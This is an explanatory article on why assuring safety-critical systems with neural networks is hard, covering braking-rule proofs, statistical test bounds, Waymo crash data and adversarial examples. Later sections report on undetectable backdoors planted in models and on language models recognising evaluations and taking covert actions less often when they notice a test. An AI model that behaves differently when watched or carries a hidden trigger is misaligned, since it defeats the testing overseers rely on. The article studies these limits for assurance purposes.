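# Formal Verification of Systems with Learned Components: Why It Is Hard and What Conditional Evidence It Gives

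## What engineers ask of a critical system, and what changes when part of it is learned

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program or design meets a precise statement of what it must do. It suits systems whose failure can kill, such as flight controls, reactor shutdown systems and car brakes, and it works best when people wrote every part of the system for a stated purpose. Many newer systems contain neural networks or sets of decision trees whose behaviour engineers fitted to examples. *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey* (Xiang, Musau and colleagues, 2018) calls such a part a learning-enabled component. Researchers can prove some things about these components, but each proof applies to the real car or aircraft only under assumptions about sensors, surroundings and use, so the evidence is conditional.

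Engineers ask for proof because critical systems must fail only very rarely. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, put the tolerable rate of catastrophic failure in a commercial airliner at about one in 10⁹ flight hours. Testing alone cannot establish such a low rate, so engineers also examine how they designed and built the system and record their reasons for believing it has few or no faults. Assurance is this work of justifying a claim that harmful behaviour will be absent or very rare.

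### From hazards to an assurance case

Engineers begin with hazard analysis. A hazard is a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm. In HAZOP, a common method of finding hazards, engineers consider what would happen if each output of the system were late, wrong or absent. For a car that brakes by itself, a late or absent brake command means that the car hits the obstacle. If the car wrongly brakes when nothing is ahead, the car behind may run into it. Engineers then change the design to remove each hazard or reduce its effects, and repeat the analysis because a safeguard can introduce new hazards (Bloomfield and Rushby's example is a fire suppression system that fails).

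After some rounds of this, the engineers have requirements, which describe what must be true in the world, for example that the car does not hit a stationary obstacle in its lane. The requirements come with assumptions about the environment, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider often the most difficult and fault-prone part of the work. A specification then defines how the system must behave to meet the requirements. An architecture divides the system into components and limits the connections between them, so that a fault in one does not spread and the most critical parts stay small. The implementation is the resulting code and hardware. An assurance case joins all of this in a structured argument. Evidence such as test results and proofs supports small claims, which together support the claim that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for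 Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) divides the process into eight steps and also includes maintenance and monitoring after the system has entered service.

Engineers distinguish validation, which shows that the requirements and specification are right for the real need and environment, from verification, which shows that a design or implementation meets its specification. Verification can in principle be perfectly accurate because it compares one written object with another. Validation compares a written object with the world, so it has to rely heavily on judgement and experience.

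Bloomfield and Rushby divide verification into three tasks:

- Intent: engineers show that the specification is correct and complete with respect to the requirements, given the architecture and the assumptions about the environment.
- Correctness: they show that the implementation is correct and complete with respect to the specification, under the same conditions.
- Innocuity: they show that any part of the implementation that does not derive from the requirements has no unacceptable effect.

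Bloomfield and Rushby adapted these tasks from the Overarching Properties, developed by a working group sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as a basis for approving aircraft equipment. Holloway (2019) explains in *Understanding the Overarching Properties* that intent, in the original wording, compares the written record of what a product should do with what the people concerned need. Bloomfield and Rushby put most of that comparison under validation. Innocuity is also needed because software often includes code that it doesn't use. A programmer who needs two trigonometric functions may install a library of several hundred, and somebody must show that the rest can do no harm.

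The properties are very general. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) warns that they need refining before anyone can certify a product with them. Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, regard the generality as a strength, because it lets engineers apply the same three tasks to technologies that the older standards were not written for.

### A braking rule and its proof

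Suppose the car is travelling at speed v and must brake for a stationary obstacle at distance d. If full braking slows it at a constant rate a, it stops after v²/(2a) metres. At v = 20 m/s (72 km/h) and a = 8 m/s², a hard stop on a dry road, that is 400/16 = 25 m. A programmer can therefore write the rule by hand: brake fully when the measured distance is no more than v²/(2a) + m, where m is a margin.

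The margin m must cover two delays and a sensor error. The controller checks the distance only every T seconds, the brakes take τ seconds to engage fully, and the sensor may overstate the distance by up to e metres. Suppose a check finds the measured distance just above the threshold. The true distance is then more than v²/(2a) + m − e. The car covers at most another v(T + τ) metres before full braking, and v²/(2a) while stopping. The remaining gap is more than m − e − v(T + τ), so the car stops short of the obstacle whenever m is at least e + v(T + τ). With T = 0.05 s, τ = 0.15 s and e = 1 m, the car needs a margin of 5 m at 20 m/s, and the rule triggers at 30 m.

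This proof is complete, but it assumes that the obstacle stands still, the car does not speed up between checks, the first check happens while the car is still beyond the threshold, and the tyres and road deliver 8 m/s² of braking. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², the stopping distance is 50 m, so a car that begins full braking at 25 m hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s. The algebra is still correct, but the fault lies in validation, because the model assumed more braking than the road allows.

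For the hand-written rule, the three verification tasks are modest. The algebra establishes intent by showing that the specification (brake at the threshold) implies the requirement (no collision). For correctness, a reviewer finds the line of code that computes v²/(2a) + m, checks its units and its behaviour at extreme values, and names the requirement it serves. Engineers call the link between code and requirement traceability, and Goodloe, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, describes it as one of the things avionics verification relies on most heavily. He also asks for an "actionable specification", meaning requirements refined into a precise relation: if condition ψ holds at the start and the program runs, condition φ holds at the end. For innocuity, engineers must show that other routines the processor may run, such as one that logs data for accident investigators,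 cannot delay the brake command.

### How a network and a tree compute

Now replace the rule by a small neural network that receives the same two numbers, d and v. The network consists of units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. This last operation, max(0, z), is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and it gives the ReLU network its name. Further layers treat the outputs of earlier units as their inputs, and a final sum yields a score; here a score of zero or more means "brake". A network with four such units and a fixed margin of 5 m can come close to the hand-written rule:

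score = 0.625·max(0, v) + 1.25·max(0, v − 10) + 1.25·max(0, v − 20) − max(0, d) + 5

At 20 m/s and 28 m, the score is 12.5 + 12.5 + 0 − 28 + 5 = 2, and the car brakes. At the same speed and 32 m, the score is −2, and the car drives on. The three terms in v add up to a piecewise-linear function that equals v²/16 at 0, 10, 20 and 30 m/s and is slightly higher in between, so the approximation makes the car brake slightly early, which is safer than braking late.

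In practice, a training program sets the weights. Engineers collect examples, here distances and speeds with the right command for each, and fix some settings such as the number of units. The program starts from arbitrary weights, computes the scores for a batch of examples and measures the error with a loss L, which grows as the scores depart from the right answers. It then replaces every weight w by w − η·∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size, and repeats this many thousands of times until the average loss is low. The National Academies point out that an average treats all errors alike, though some situations lead to much worse harm than others. The resulting weights are numbers such as 0.3817, spread over many units, rather than round figures like 10 and 20. A second training run from another starting point would probably give quite different weights with nearly the same behaviour.

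A decision tree compares one input with a threshold at each branching point and follows the result to the next, until it reaches a leaf that holds the output. For example, one small tree first compares v with 15 m/s. At or below that speed, it outputs "brake" when d is 20 m or less; above that speed, it does so when d is 30 m or less. During training, a program sets the thresholds by trying many comparisons and keeping the one that best separates the "brake" examples from the rest. It repeats this within each group until the groups are nearly uniform or the tree reaches its maximum depth. The resulting tree approximates a smooth curve in steps. At 25 m/s, the hand-written rule with its 5 m margin brakes at 44 m, whereas this tree brakes only at 30 m. More branches make the steps smaller. Practitioners also often combine hundreds of trees into a tree ensemble, which sums their outputs or takes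 a vote.

The second substitution matters more. It replaces the distance sensor with a camera and another network that estimates d. The sensor returned one number with a known error e, whereas the camera returns perhaps a million pixel values per image, which a network with millions of weights must turn into a distance. This network does the same arithmetic as the four-unit example, but vastly more of it.

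### The three tasks again

The first substitution preserves intent, because the formula v²/(2a) + m can still serve as a specification for the small network or the tree, and the algebra still connects it to the requirement. Goodloe recommends that builders of critical systems keep to cases like this one, and names aircraft collision avoidance as another. Nobody knows how to define an obstacle in terms of pixels, so the camera network has no such specification, and data take its place. According to the National Academies, a set of training examples is the specification of a learned component, and *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) repeats the slogan "data is the new specification". But a set of examples gives the right answer only for those examples, so an engineer cannot use it to derive "no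 collision" the way one can use algebra to derive it from the rule.

Correctness suffers in both substitutions, because no requirement can be traced to a weight. DO-178C, the guideline for airborne software, expects requirements to be traceable through a low-level design to the code and back. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) observes that a trained network has no such design, and that the training process and weights take the place of source code but are not determined by the requirements document. The paper also blames a lack of determinism, which seems wrong for the usual case, since a network with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same input. But the output comes with no reason that a person could check. A reviewer can confirm that the program does the arithmetic correctly, but nobody can explain why a value of 0.3817 for a particular weight makes the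 car stop in time. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) adds scale as a further difficulty, since a model may have millions of parameters, with different subsets active for different inputs.

The loss also makes a familiar check on testing ineffective. For the most critical airborne software, DO-178C requires tests in which every decision in the code, and every condition within a decision, takes each possible outcome. In hand-written code, a branch that no test reaches points to a forgotten requirement or an unwanted function. In a neural network, almost every line runs on every input, so one test image covers nearly all of the code. Some researchers instead measure how many of the network's units the tests activate, but Goodloe finds this kind of coverage easy to achieve and not very meaningful. Bensalem and colleagues explain that a unit,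 unlike a program variable, has no clear meaning of its own.

A small decision tree avoids part of this problem. Each path through it can be read as a rule, and a reviewer who compares the leaves with the formula will find the mistake at 25 m/s. This kind of review is impractical when several hundred trees vote on the output.

Innocuity presupposes that engineers can separate the parts of an implementation that the requirements call for from the parts that they do not. In a network, no module has its own purpose, and the same weights produce both wanted and unwanted behaviour. Above 30 m/s, the four-unit network continues its last straight segment, so at 40 m/s it allows 87.5 m for stopping when stopping takes 100 m. No requirement calls for this behaviour, but engineers cannot delete it as they could an unused library function. The National Academies report a classifier of bears and dogs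 that relied on snow in the background as critical evidence for bears. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of civil avionics, treats managing unintended behaviour as a problem inherent in learned software.

Daw and Holloway describe a neural network that monitors the health of a battery in an aircraft's recorder power supply. The engineers could not fully demonstrate intent or correctness because they could not show that their data were representative, but they did establish innocuity. Engineers can argue that a component is harmless by limiting what its output can do to the rest of the aircraft, which does not require understanding the weights. This is much harder to argue for a network that commands the brakes or is the only source of the distance.

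### What survives

Much of classical practice does not depend on how a component was built. A car must not hit an obstacle, whether a formula or a network computes the brake command. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that hazard analysis and requirements validation remain feasible when the learned part has a specific function, though the list of possible output faults may need new entries, such as "is biased". The assurance case keeps its form. The program that performs the network's multiplications is ordinary software, and engineers can trace and test it as such.

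Architecture matters more when part of the system is learned. If engineers cannot explain a component, they can still place a conventional one beside it as a guard, such as a radar with the hand-written rule, which brakes at the threshold whatever the camera network outputs. How far an assurance case may also rely on the learned component itself is disputed.

The development process fits less well. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a mismatch between machine learning, where developers go back and forth between data and training, and aviation standards, under which documents are expected to pass through fixed phases in order. However, *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) reviews the current airborne standards and concludes that a learned system of low criticality can meet every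 objective in them, given certain assumptions about how its developers work.

At the other end of the scale, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), a study for the FAA, concerns a hypothetical system in which neural networks use camera images to keep an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. Paul, Prince and colleagues assigned the system level A, the most demanding level of design assurance. They could still carry out a hazard assessment, from the whole system down to the individual network, and write requirements at three levels of detail. They also set a requirement for the flight management system, the conventional component that receives the networks' output. They regard the resulting safety arguments as a foundation and say the approach needs further work before it is robust and practical.

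## What stimulus-response testing can and cannot establish

In stimulus-response testing, engineers give a system chosen inputs and judge its outputs, without using knowledge of how it works inside. The method works equally well on a formula, a tree ensemble and a network with millions of weights, even if nobody can explain those weights. To support a claim about safety with passed tests, however, engineers need a statistical argument, and its premises are often hard to satisfy when part of the system is learned.

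### What a run without failures shows

Suppose a system fails on each test with the same unknown probability p, and the tests are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the outcome of another. The system then passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, engineers rule out every value of p for which this probability is below 5%. The largest remaining value satisfies

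(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 3,000 tests without a failure, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the system fails on at most about one input in 1,000. The same bound holds for continuous operation if n is the number of hours and p is the failure rate per hour. The 95% confidence means that a system with a failure probability above 3/n would pass all n tests less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular system is safe.

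Engineers may also want to know how long the system will go on without failing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) treated this question in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If failures arrive at a constant rate λ per hour, the system survives t hours with probability e^(−λt). An engineer who knows nothing about λ beforehand can treat all its values as equally plausible. After n hours without failure, the plausibility of each value is n·e^(−λn), which favours low rates. Averaging the chance of surviving t further hours over all values of λ gives

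∫ n·e^(−λn)·e^(−λt) dλ = n/(n + t)

For t = n this is 1/2, so n failure-free hours, with no other evidence, give about even odds of another n hours without failure and only about a 9% chance of another 10n.

### One failure in a billion hours

By the 3/n bound, engineers would need 3 billion failure-free hours to support the airliner target of 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour, which would take one aircraft about 340,000 years. Even a 50% chance of a billion hours without failure requires a billion hours of testing, which Bloomfield and Rushby point out would take well over 100 years with 1,000 copies of the system.

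Butler and Finelli (1993) reach the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for a slightly different target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. The mean time to failure is then 10¹⁰ hours. Testing one unit until it fails would take 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 units until one fails would take 114 years. A single failure is also too few for a good estimate. They add that such systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten units at once.

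Repairing each fault as it appears does not shorten testing time enough. Butler and Finelli examined an experiment in which programmers removed six faults from a program one after another, and the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. A flight control system that processes ten inputs per second would need a probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach that level, and the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Developers of learned components also repair their systems by adding the failures they find to the training data. They find the common failures first, and each rarer one takes longer to find.

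The number of inputs matters more than the number of hours. If a system receives one input per day and a test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula gives about 1.3 years of testing for the same target. This could suit a protection system that seldom has to act, provided that one short test represents one demand. A network that reads a camera image ten times a second would need far more testing time.

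### Road deaths and the robotaxi record

Road deaths are more frequent than airliner crashes, and so easier to study by testing. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses the American rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the bound derived above, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. If the cars do have fatal crashes, estimating their death rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so a few million miles are enough to test a claim about them.

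Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has now almost reached the first of these distances. Its September 2026 analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June, and Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* gives the total as 271.3 million. There was at least one death over that distance. According to *Data* (2026), on the news site Tucson.com, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025 and fell, and a passing car then hit the rider, who died in hospital. If this was the only death, the bound is 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles. With no deaths, it would have been 1.10, just above the human average. The death counts even though the Waymo car may have done nothing wrong, because the American average also includes deaths regardless of fault.

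Waymo's mileage does not yet show that its cars are involved in fewer deaths than human drivers. Clubic notes that the company does not yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately. The comparison with human drivers is also rough, because the American average covers every kind of road, while Waymo drives mainly in cities.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Clubic puts the reduction in these serious crashes at 55, which implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance could have favoured Waymo, but even the 95% upper bound for 3 observed crashes, about 7.8, is 87% below 58. The human figure is more uncertain, because Waymo calculated it from police reports with a 32% correction for injury crashes that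 drivers do not report. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* adds that the comparison excludes freeways and cannot account for the time of day.

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the research institute of American car insurers, published an independent comparison of Waymo and human drivers that covers 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. According to Clubic, the institute found that Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. For crashes of all kinds, TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

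These totals average over seven years of changing software, because the miles go back to 2019 and Waymo's announcement does not divide them by release. About 50 million of the miles come from April to June 2026. If Waymo had used one unchanged version in those months and nobody had died, the upper bound on that version's death rate would be 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human average. The same distance would be enough to compare injury crash rates, since human drivers would have had nearly 190 injury crashes over it at the rate Auto.cz reports.

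### The premises

Both calculations require tests that engineers draw at random from the operational profile, which is how often different inputs and situations occur in real use. Suppose 2% of a car's driving is on wet roads, but none of its tests are. Three million passed tests would then suggest a bound of one failure in a million, but the car might fail every time the road is wet, so the true bound for all driving is about 2%. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that simply using a system "randomly" does not produce a sample from the profile. Waymo's record has a similar gap, since according to Auto.cz it practically never snows in the cities where the record was collected. In July 2026 the company announced that it was preparing to drive without a human specialist in Denver, where it does snow. A held-out test set, which developers set aside from the data they collected for training, has the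 same weakness if those data differ from real use.

A person or program must also judge every output correctly. If the judge overlooks half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/n, and if it overlooks every failure of a certain kind, there is no bound for that kind. For the hand-written braking rule, the formula can serve as the judge. For a camera network, the judge needs the true distance to each obstacle, which usually comes from human labels or another sensor, both of which have errors. On the road, it may be unclear what counts as a failure. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a Waymo car that took a wrong turn onto a freeway it was not qualified to use and stopped in a lane. More than two minutes later, a driver steering around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. A judge who looked only for collisions with the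 Waymo car would have missed its own failure, the wrong turn.

Independence is easy to lose when the inputs are images. One hour of video at ten frames per second has 36,000 frames, and if a network gets them all right, the formula gives an upper bound of 1 in 12,000 on the failure probability. But neighbouring frames are almost identical. If the hour contains only 60 distinct scenes, the effective n is closer to 60 and the bound is about 5%.

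Finally, the system must stay the same. Retraining a network changes its weights, so strictly speaking n returns to zero. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes a mailing-list exchange in which Strigini defends Kalra and Paddock's conclusion and states that it assumes the system and the way people use it do not vary. In practice both vary. Waymo, for example, paused its freeway service in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle construction sites. Such a change may well make the cars safer, but engineers need some argument other than the old mileage to show that. Bloomfield and Rushby add that even unchanged software can behave differently after running for a long time, for example because errors build up in its memory.

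### Adding a prior belief in the absence of faults

Engineers certify airliners without testing them for a billion hours. Someone who knows only that a system has run for n hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for n more. But engineers who have examined its design may already have good reason to believe that it contains no dangerous fault. Conservative Bayesian inference combines this belief with the test results and makes the least favourable assumption about everything the belief does not specify.

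Suppose engineers are 95% confident that a system has no faults and therefore never fails. The remaining 5% covers every possible failure rate. Let x be the chance that a faulty system survives n hours, so that it survives 11n hours with probability x¹¹. (If the 5% is spread over several failure rates, the average of x¹¹ can only be higher than the eleventh power of the average x, so a single rate is the worst case.) Once the system has survived n hours, the probability that it survives 10n more is

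(0.95 + 0.05·x¹¹) / (0.95 + 0.05·x)

The result is 1 at x = 1, where the fault never shows, and at x = 0, where the tests would certainly have exposed it. It reaches its minimum of 0.964 at x ≈ 0.78, where the fault is rare enough to have escaped the tests but common enough to appear soon afterwards. With the prior belief, n failure-free hours therefore give at least about a 96% probability of 10n more, compared with 9% without that belief.

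Bloomfield and Rushby combine this result with what they call bootstrapping. A new aircraft type has to reach perhaps 10⁹ hours over its lifetime, but in the first year only a few aircraft fly, for perhaps 10⁵ hours in all. Engineers need only 10⁴ hours of testing to support the first year, and the hours flown in that year help support the next. Bloomfield and Rushby accept the safety researcher Philip Koopman's objection that early users bear more risk, but argue that the risk is tolerable at every stage if the prior confidence is well justified.

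That condition matters because nearly all of the 96% comes from the prior. An engineer who is 95% sure that a system has no faults would put the chance of survival at 95% or more before any testing. With a prior of 50%, the same formula guarantees a probability of only about 60%, and with a prior of 10%, about 16%. Testing can rule out frequent failures, but it does little to raise a low initial confidence that rare ones are absent.

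A prior of 95% has no obvious source for a learned component. In conventional software it comes from understanding the design and code, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider such understanding infeasible for machine learning at present.

A proof could replace that understanding in simple cases. If engineers prove that the small braking network brakes whenever the hand-written rule does, they have good reason to be confident in it. Most camera networks make some mistakes on held-out images, so the belief that one has no faults would usually be false. The belief has to be weaker, for example that the mistakes never last long enough to delay the brakes dangerously. Whether that is true depends on the rest of the car as well as on the network.

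A developer might also cite earlier releases made by the same process, but by the 3/n bound it takes about 60 releases without a dangerous fault to support the claim that at most 5% of releases have one. The developer would also need a long enough record of each release to know that it had no such fault.

### Failures that random tests miss

Random testing is unlikely to reveal some failures that a targeted search can find easily. *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) showed that changing an image's pixels too slightly for people to notice could make image classifiers give wrong answers. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples.

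A simplified calculation shows why random tests miss adversarial examples. Suppose a network reports an obstacle whenever an image's score is zero or more, and one image scores 2. The image has a million pixel values, each between 0 and 1. Near this image, the score changes almost linearly, by 0.001 times the change in each value, and brightening a pixel raises the score for some pixels and lowers it for others. An attacker may change each value by 0.004, about one step on the usual scale of 256. By choosing the harmful direction for every pixel, the attacker lowers the score by 0.004 × 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 4, to −2, and the network no longer reports an obstacle. If a tester chooses the directions at random, most of the changes cancel out. The typical total is 0.004 × 0.001 × √1,000,000 = 0.004, which is 500 times too small to alter the decision.

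How much this matters for safety depends on who supplies the inputs. Sensor noise is very unlikely to shift a million pixels in the harmful direction at once, so a bound from random tests may still be right for ordinary driving. The bound no longer applies if somebody deliberately puts stickers on road signs, because the operational profile then includes inputs chosen to cause failure.

Testers can use the attacker's method on whole systems. In search-based falsification, they write the requirement as a number that is negative when the system violates it. For the braking car, this can be the gap between car and obstacle at the end of a simulated run. An optimiser, a program that searches for low values of this number, then varies the conditions. Suppose the car travels at 20 m/s and full braking begins 25 m from the obstacle. On a road that allows 10 m/s² of braking, the gap is 5 m, and at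 9 m/s² it is 2.8 m. Because the gap is shrinking, the optimiser tests even weaker braking. At 7 m/s² the gap is −3.6 m, so the car hits the obstacle. The search finds the violation in three runs, and engineers can repeat the failing run to study it.

If the optimiser finds no violation, little follows. It has tried a finite number of points, and a failure between them may give no sign of its presence. The four-unit braking network shows how easily this can happen. Add the following term to its score, at the cost of three more units:

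−200,000·[max(0, v − 17.3000) − 2·max(0, v − 17.3005) + max(0, v − 17.3010)]

The term is exactly zero except between 17.3000 and 17.3010 m/s. In the middle of this band it lowers the score by 100, and the car does not brake at any distance. An optimiser that tries 17.2 and 17.4 m/s finds normal behaviour at both and no slope leading towards the failure. A search that finds no failure does not support even the 3/n bound, because the optimiser chose its tests rather than drawing them from the operational profile.

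DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes a method that combines directed search with a statistical bound. A simple statistical model, updated after each simulated test, estimates where the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions seems to be, and testers use it to help choose where to test next. They draw some tests from the region where they suspect failures and the rest from the operational profile. This makes failures more common than in real use, so they correct for it with importance sampling, multiplying each result by the probability of that test in real use divided by its probability in the test plan.

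Suppose the suspicious region makes up one in 10,000 real situations and the system fails in 1% of them, so the overall failure probability is one in a million. Ordinary sampling would need a million tests on average to find each failure. If testers instead draw half of 10,000 tests from the region, they can expect about 50 failures, each with a weight of about 0.0002. The estimate is then 50 × 0.0002 / 10,000, which is again one in a million.

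DNV reports faster convergence and tighter bounds than with ordinary sampling in two simulated cases, a car following another and a small drone keeping its height, but says that the results depend on an adequate simulator and the right operational profile. In the worked example, only about 5,000 tests fell outside the suspicious region, so even if none of them failed, the upper bound on the failure rate there is 3/5,000, or 600 in a million. Engineers can use importance sampling to measure a known danger with fewer tests, but they still need some other reason to believe that there are no failures elsewhere.

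### Why coverage does not fill the gap

If the narrow failure at 17.3 m/s had come from hand-written code, that code would contain a condition such as "if v is between 17.3000 and 17.3010". The coverage rules in DO-178C would require testers to make this condition true at least once, and they would see the car fail to brake.

The network has no such condition, and unit coverage does not replace it, even if the tests must make each unit both active and inactive. All three added units are inactive at 10 m/s and active at 20 m/s, so two ordinary tests fully cover these units and miss the failure. Inside the band, the first added unit is active while the third is not, and testers could require every such combination. But k units have up to 2ᵏ combinations, which is more than a million for 20 units and too many to test for a few hundred. Some combinations are also impossible, so one that never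 appears in the tests may be either untested or impossible.

Experiments have given little support to the simpler measure, neuron coverage. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada et al., 2020) reports that test sets generated to increase the share of active units revealed fewer defects and contained less natural images. Low coverage can still show that a test set is very narrow.

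### Planted behaviour that no test can find

A careful reader of the extended braking network would notice the suspicious weight of 200,000. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that someone who trains a model for others can hide unwanted behaviour much better than this. A backdoor is a secret way to make the model give a wrong output. The person who planted it holds a key that lets them change almost any input slightly so that the model gives the output they want.

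Their most general construction uses digital signatures, which software companies use to prove that an update comes from them. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, but anyone can check one. The altered model computes the same output as the original, then checks whether certain small details of the input form a valid signature of the rest. If they do, it changes the output. A tester who found an input on which the two models differ would have forged a signature. So if signatures are secure against forgery, no tester with a realistic amount of computing time can find such an input by running the model.

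In this construction, someone who reads the network itself might still discover the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a construction for one training method, random Fourier features, in which even someone with all the weights cannot efficiently distinguish the altered model from an honestly trained one. This second construction rests on a stronger assumption, that a mathematical problem related to those behind some modern encryption is hard to solve.

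The theorems concern deliberate sabotage and do not imply that ordinary training produces such behaviour by accident. They do show that no general test method, however good, can clear every model regardless of its origin. An operator who buys a trained network therefore has to test it and also either trust the supplier or control how the supplier trains it.

### Systems that recognise a test

A manufacturer can design a product to behave differently when it is tested, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the cars' engine software used steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect official emissions tests, in which a car stands on rollers and follows a fixed schedule of speeds. During a test, the software switched the emission controls fully on. In normal driving it reduced their effect,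 and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More of these laboratory tests would not have revealed the higher emissions, because each would have triggered the same response. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road.

The tests were not drawn from the operational profile, and the software could distinguish tests from normal use, so the statistical bound of 3/n applies only to the car's behaviour in tests. If a learned system can pick up this difference from its training data, no programmer needs to write the switch.

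Large language models, which are networks trained to produce text, can often tell a test from real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) gave models transcripts of both and asked for the probability that each was a test. For a random pair of one test and one real conversation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the test the higher probability 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group reached 92%.

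A model that can recognise a test may or may not behave differently in one. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) measured how often models took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information, while altering the written reasoning the models produced before acting. Covert actions became less frequent when the reasoning included the thought that the situation was a test, and more frequent when the researchers removed such thoughts. The failure rates in these tests may therefore be lower than in real use. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable.

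## Why accuracy on the training distribution is not an assurance claim

Developers usually judge a learned component by its accuracy on held-out examples. Let P, the training distribution, be the probability distribution behind both these and the training examples. A good result on the held-out examples supports an accuracy claim:

*On inputs drawn from P, the component is wrong with probability at most e.*

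An assurance case needs a safety claim:

*In this operational design domain, hazardous failures occur at most r times per hour.*

An accuracy claim concerns single inputs, counts all errors alike and holds only for the training distribution, P. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues describe held-out validation as a contract about a model's aggregate performance on future data from P. A safety claim concerns the system in its operational design domain, the stated set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which engineers intend it to work. To support that claim with an accuracy figure, engineers must also know how often the component runs, which of its errors are dangerous, and how the inputs in use differ from P.

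### From single images to hours of driving

Suppose a neural network gives the right answer on all of 10,000 independent held-out camera images. By the 3/n bound for failure-free tests, its error probability is at most 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. At 20 images a second the network processes 72,000 images an hour, so the bound allows about 22 wrong outputs an hour. The true number may be much lower, but this test cannot show that. *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (Dietterich, 2025) gives one death in 10⁸ hours as an example of an acceptable risk for a lorry on a freeway. Even if only one wrong output in a million killed somebody, 22 an hour would be about 2,000 times that risk.

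The danger from these errors depends on whether they come singly or in runs. Engineers could design the car to disregard any output that does not persist for three images. If errors were independent, three in a row would occur (3 × 10⁻⁴)³ × 72,000 ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, or once in about 500,000 hours. But neighbouring images are nearly identical, so an error on one makes an error on the next more likely. If the probability that one error follows another is 0.9, the 22 wrong outputs form about two runs an hour with an average length of ten images. Of these runs, 81% last for at least three images, so the car meets a persistent error nearly twice an hour. An average run lasts half a second, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 10 m, twice the margin in the braking rule.

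Both cases have the same error rate per image, so accuracy on separate images cannot distinguish them. The order of the errors mattered in the fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (Ryan and McDermid, 2024) recounts that the automated driving system failed to recognise a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. The system repeatedly changed its classification of her and each time lost the information about her path.

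Errors also differ in severity. Many of the 22 may be harmless, such as when the network briefly misclassifies a distant tree as a pole. But they may also occur mainly in images where an error could cause a collision. Suppose a close obstacle in the car's lane appears in one image in 1,000. The held-out set then contains only about ten such images, and a network that misses 26% of close obstacles still has a 5% chance of getting all ten right. For these images, the test therefore supports an error bound of 26%, not 0.03%.

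### When the conditions of use differ from the data

So far the inputs in use have come from P. Now let them come from another distribution Q, and let E be the set of inputs on which the network is wrong. Its error is P(E) under the training distribution and Q(E) in use. The total variation distance TV(P, Q) is the largest difference between P(A) and Q(A) over all sets of inputs A. Since E is one of these sets,

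Q(E) ≤ P(E) + TV(P, Q)

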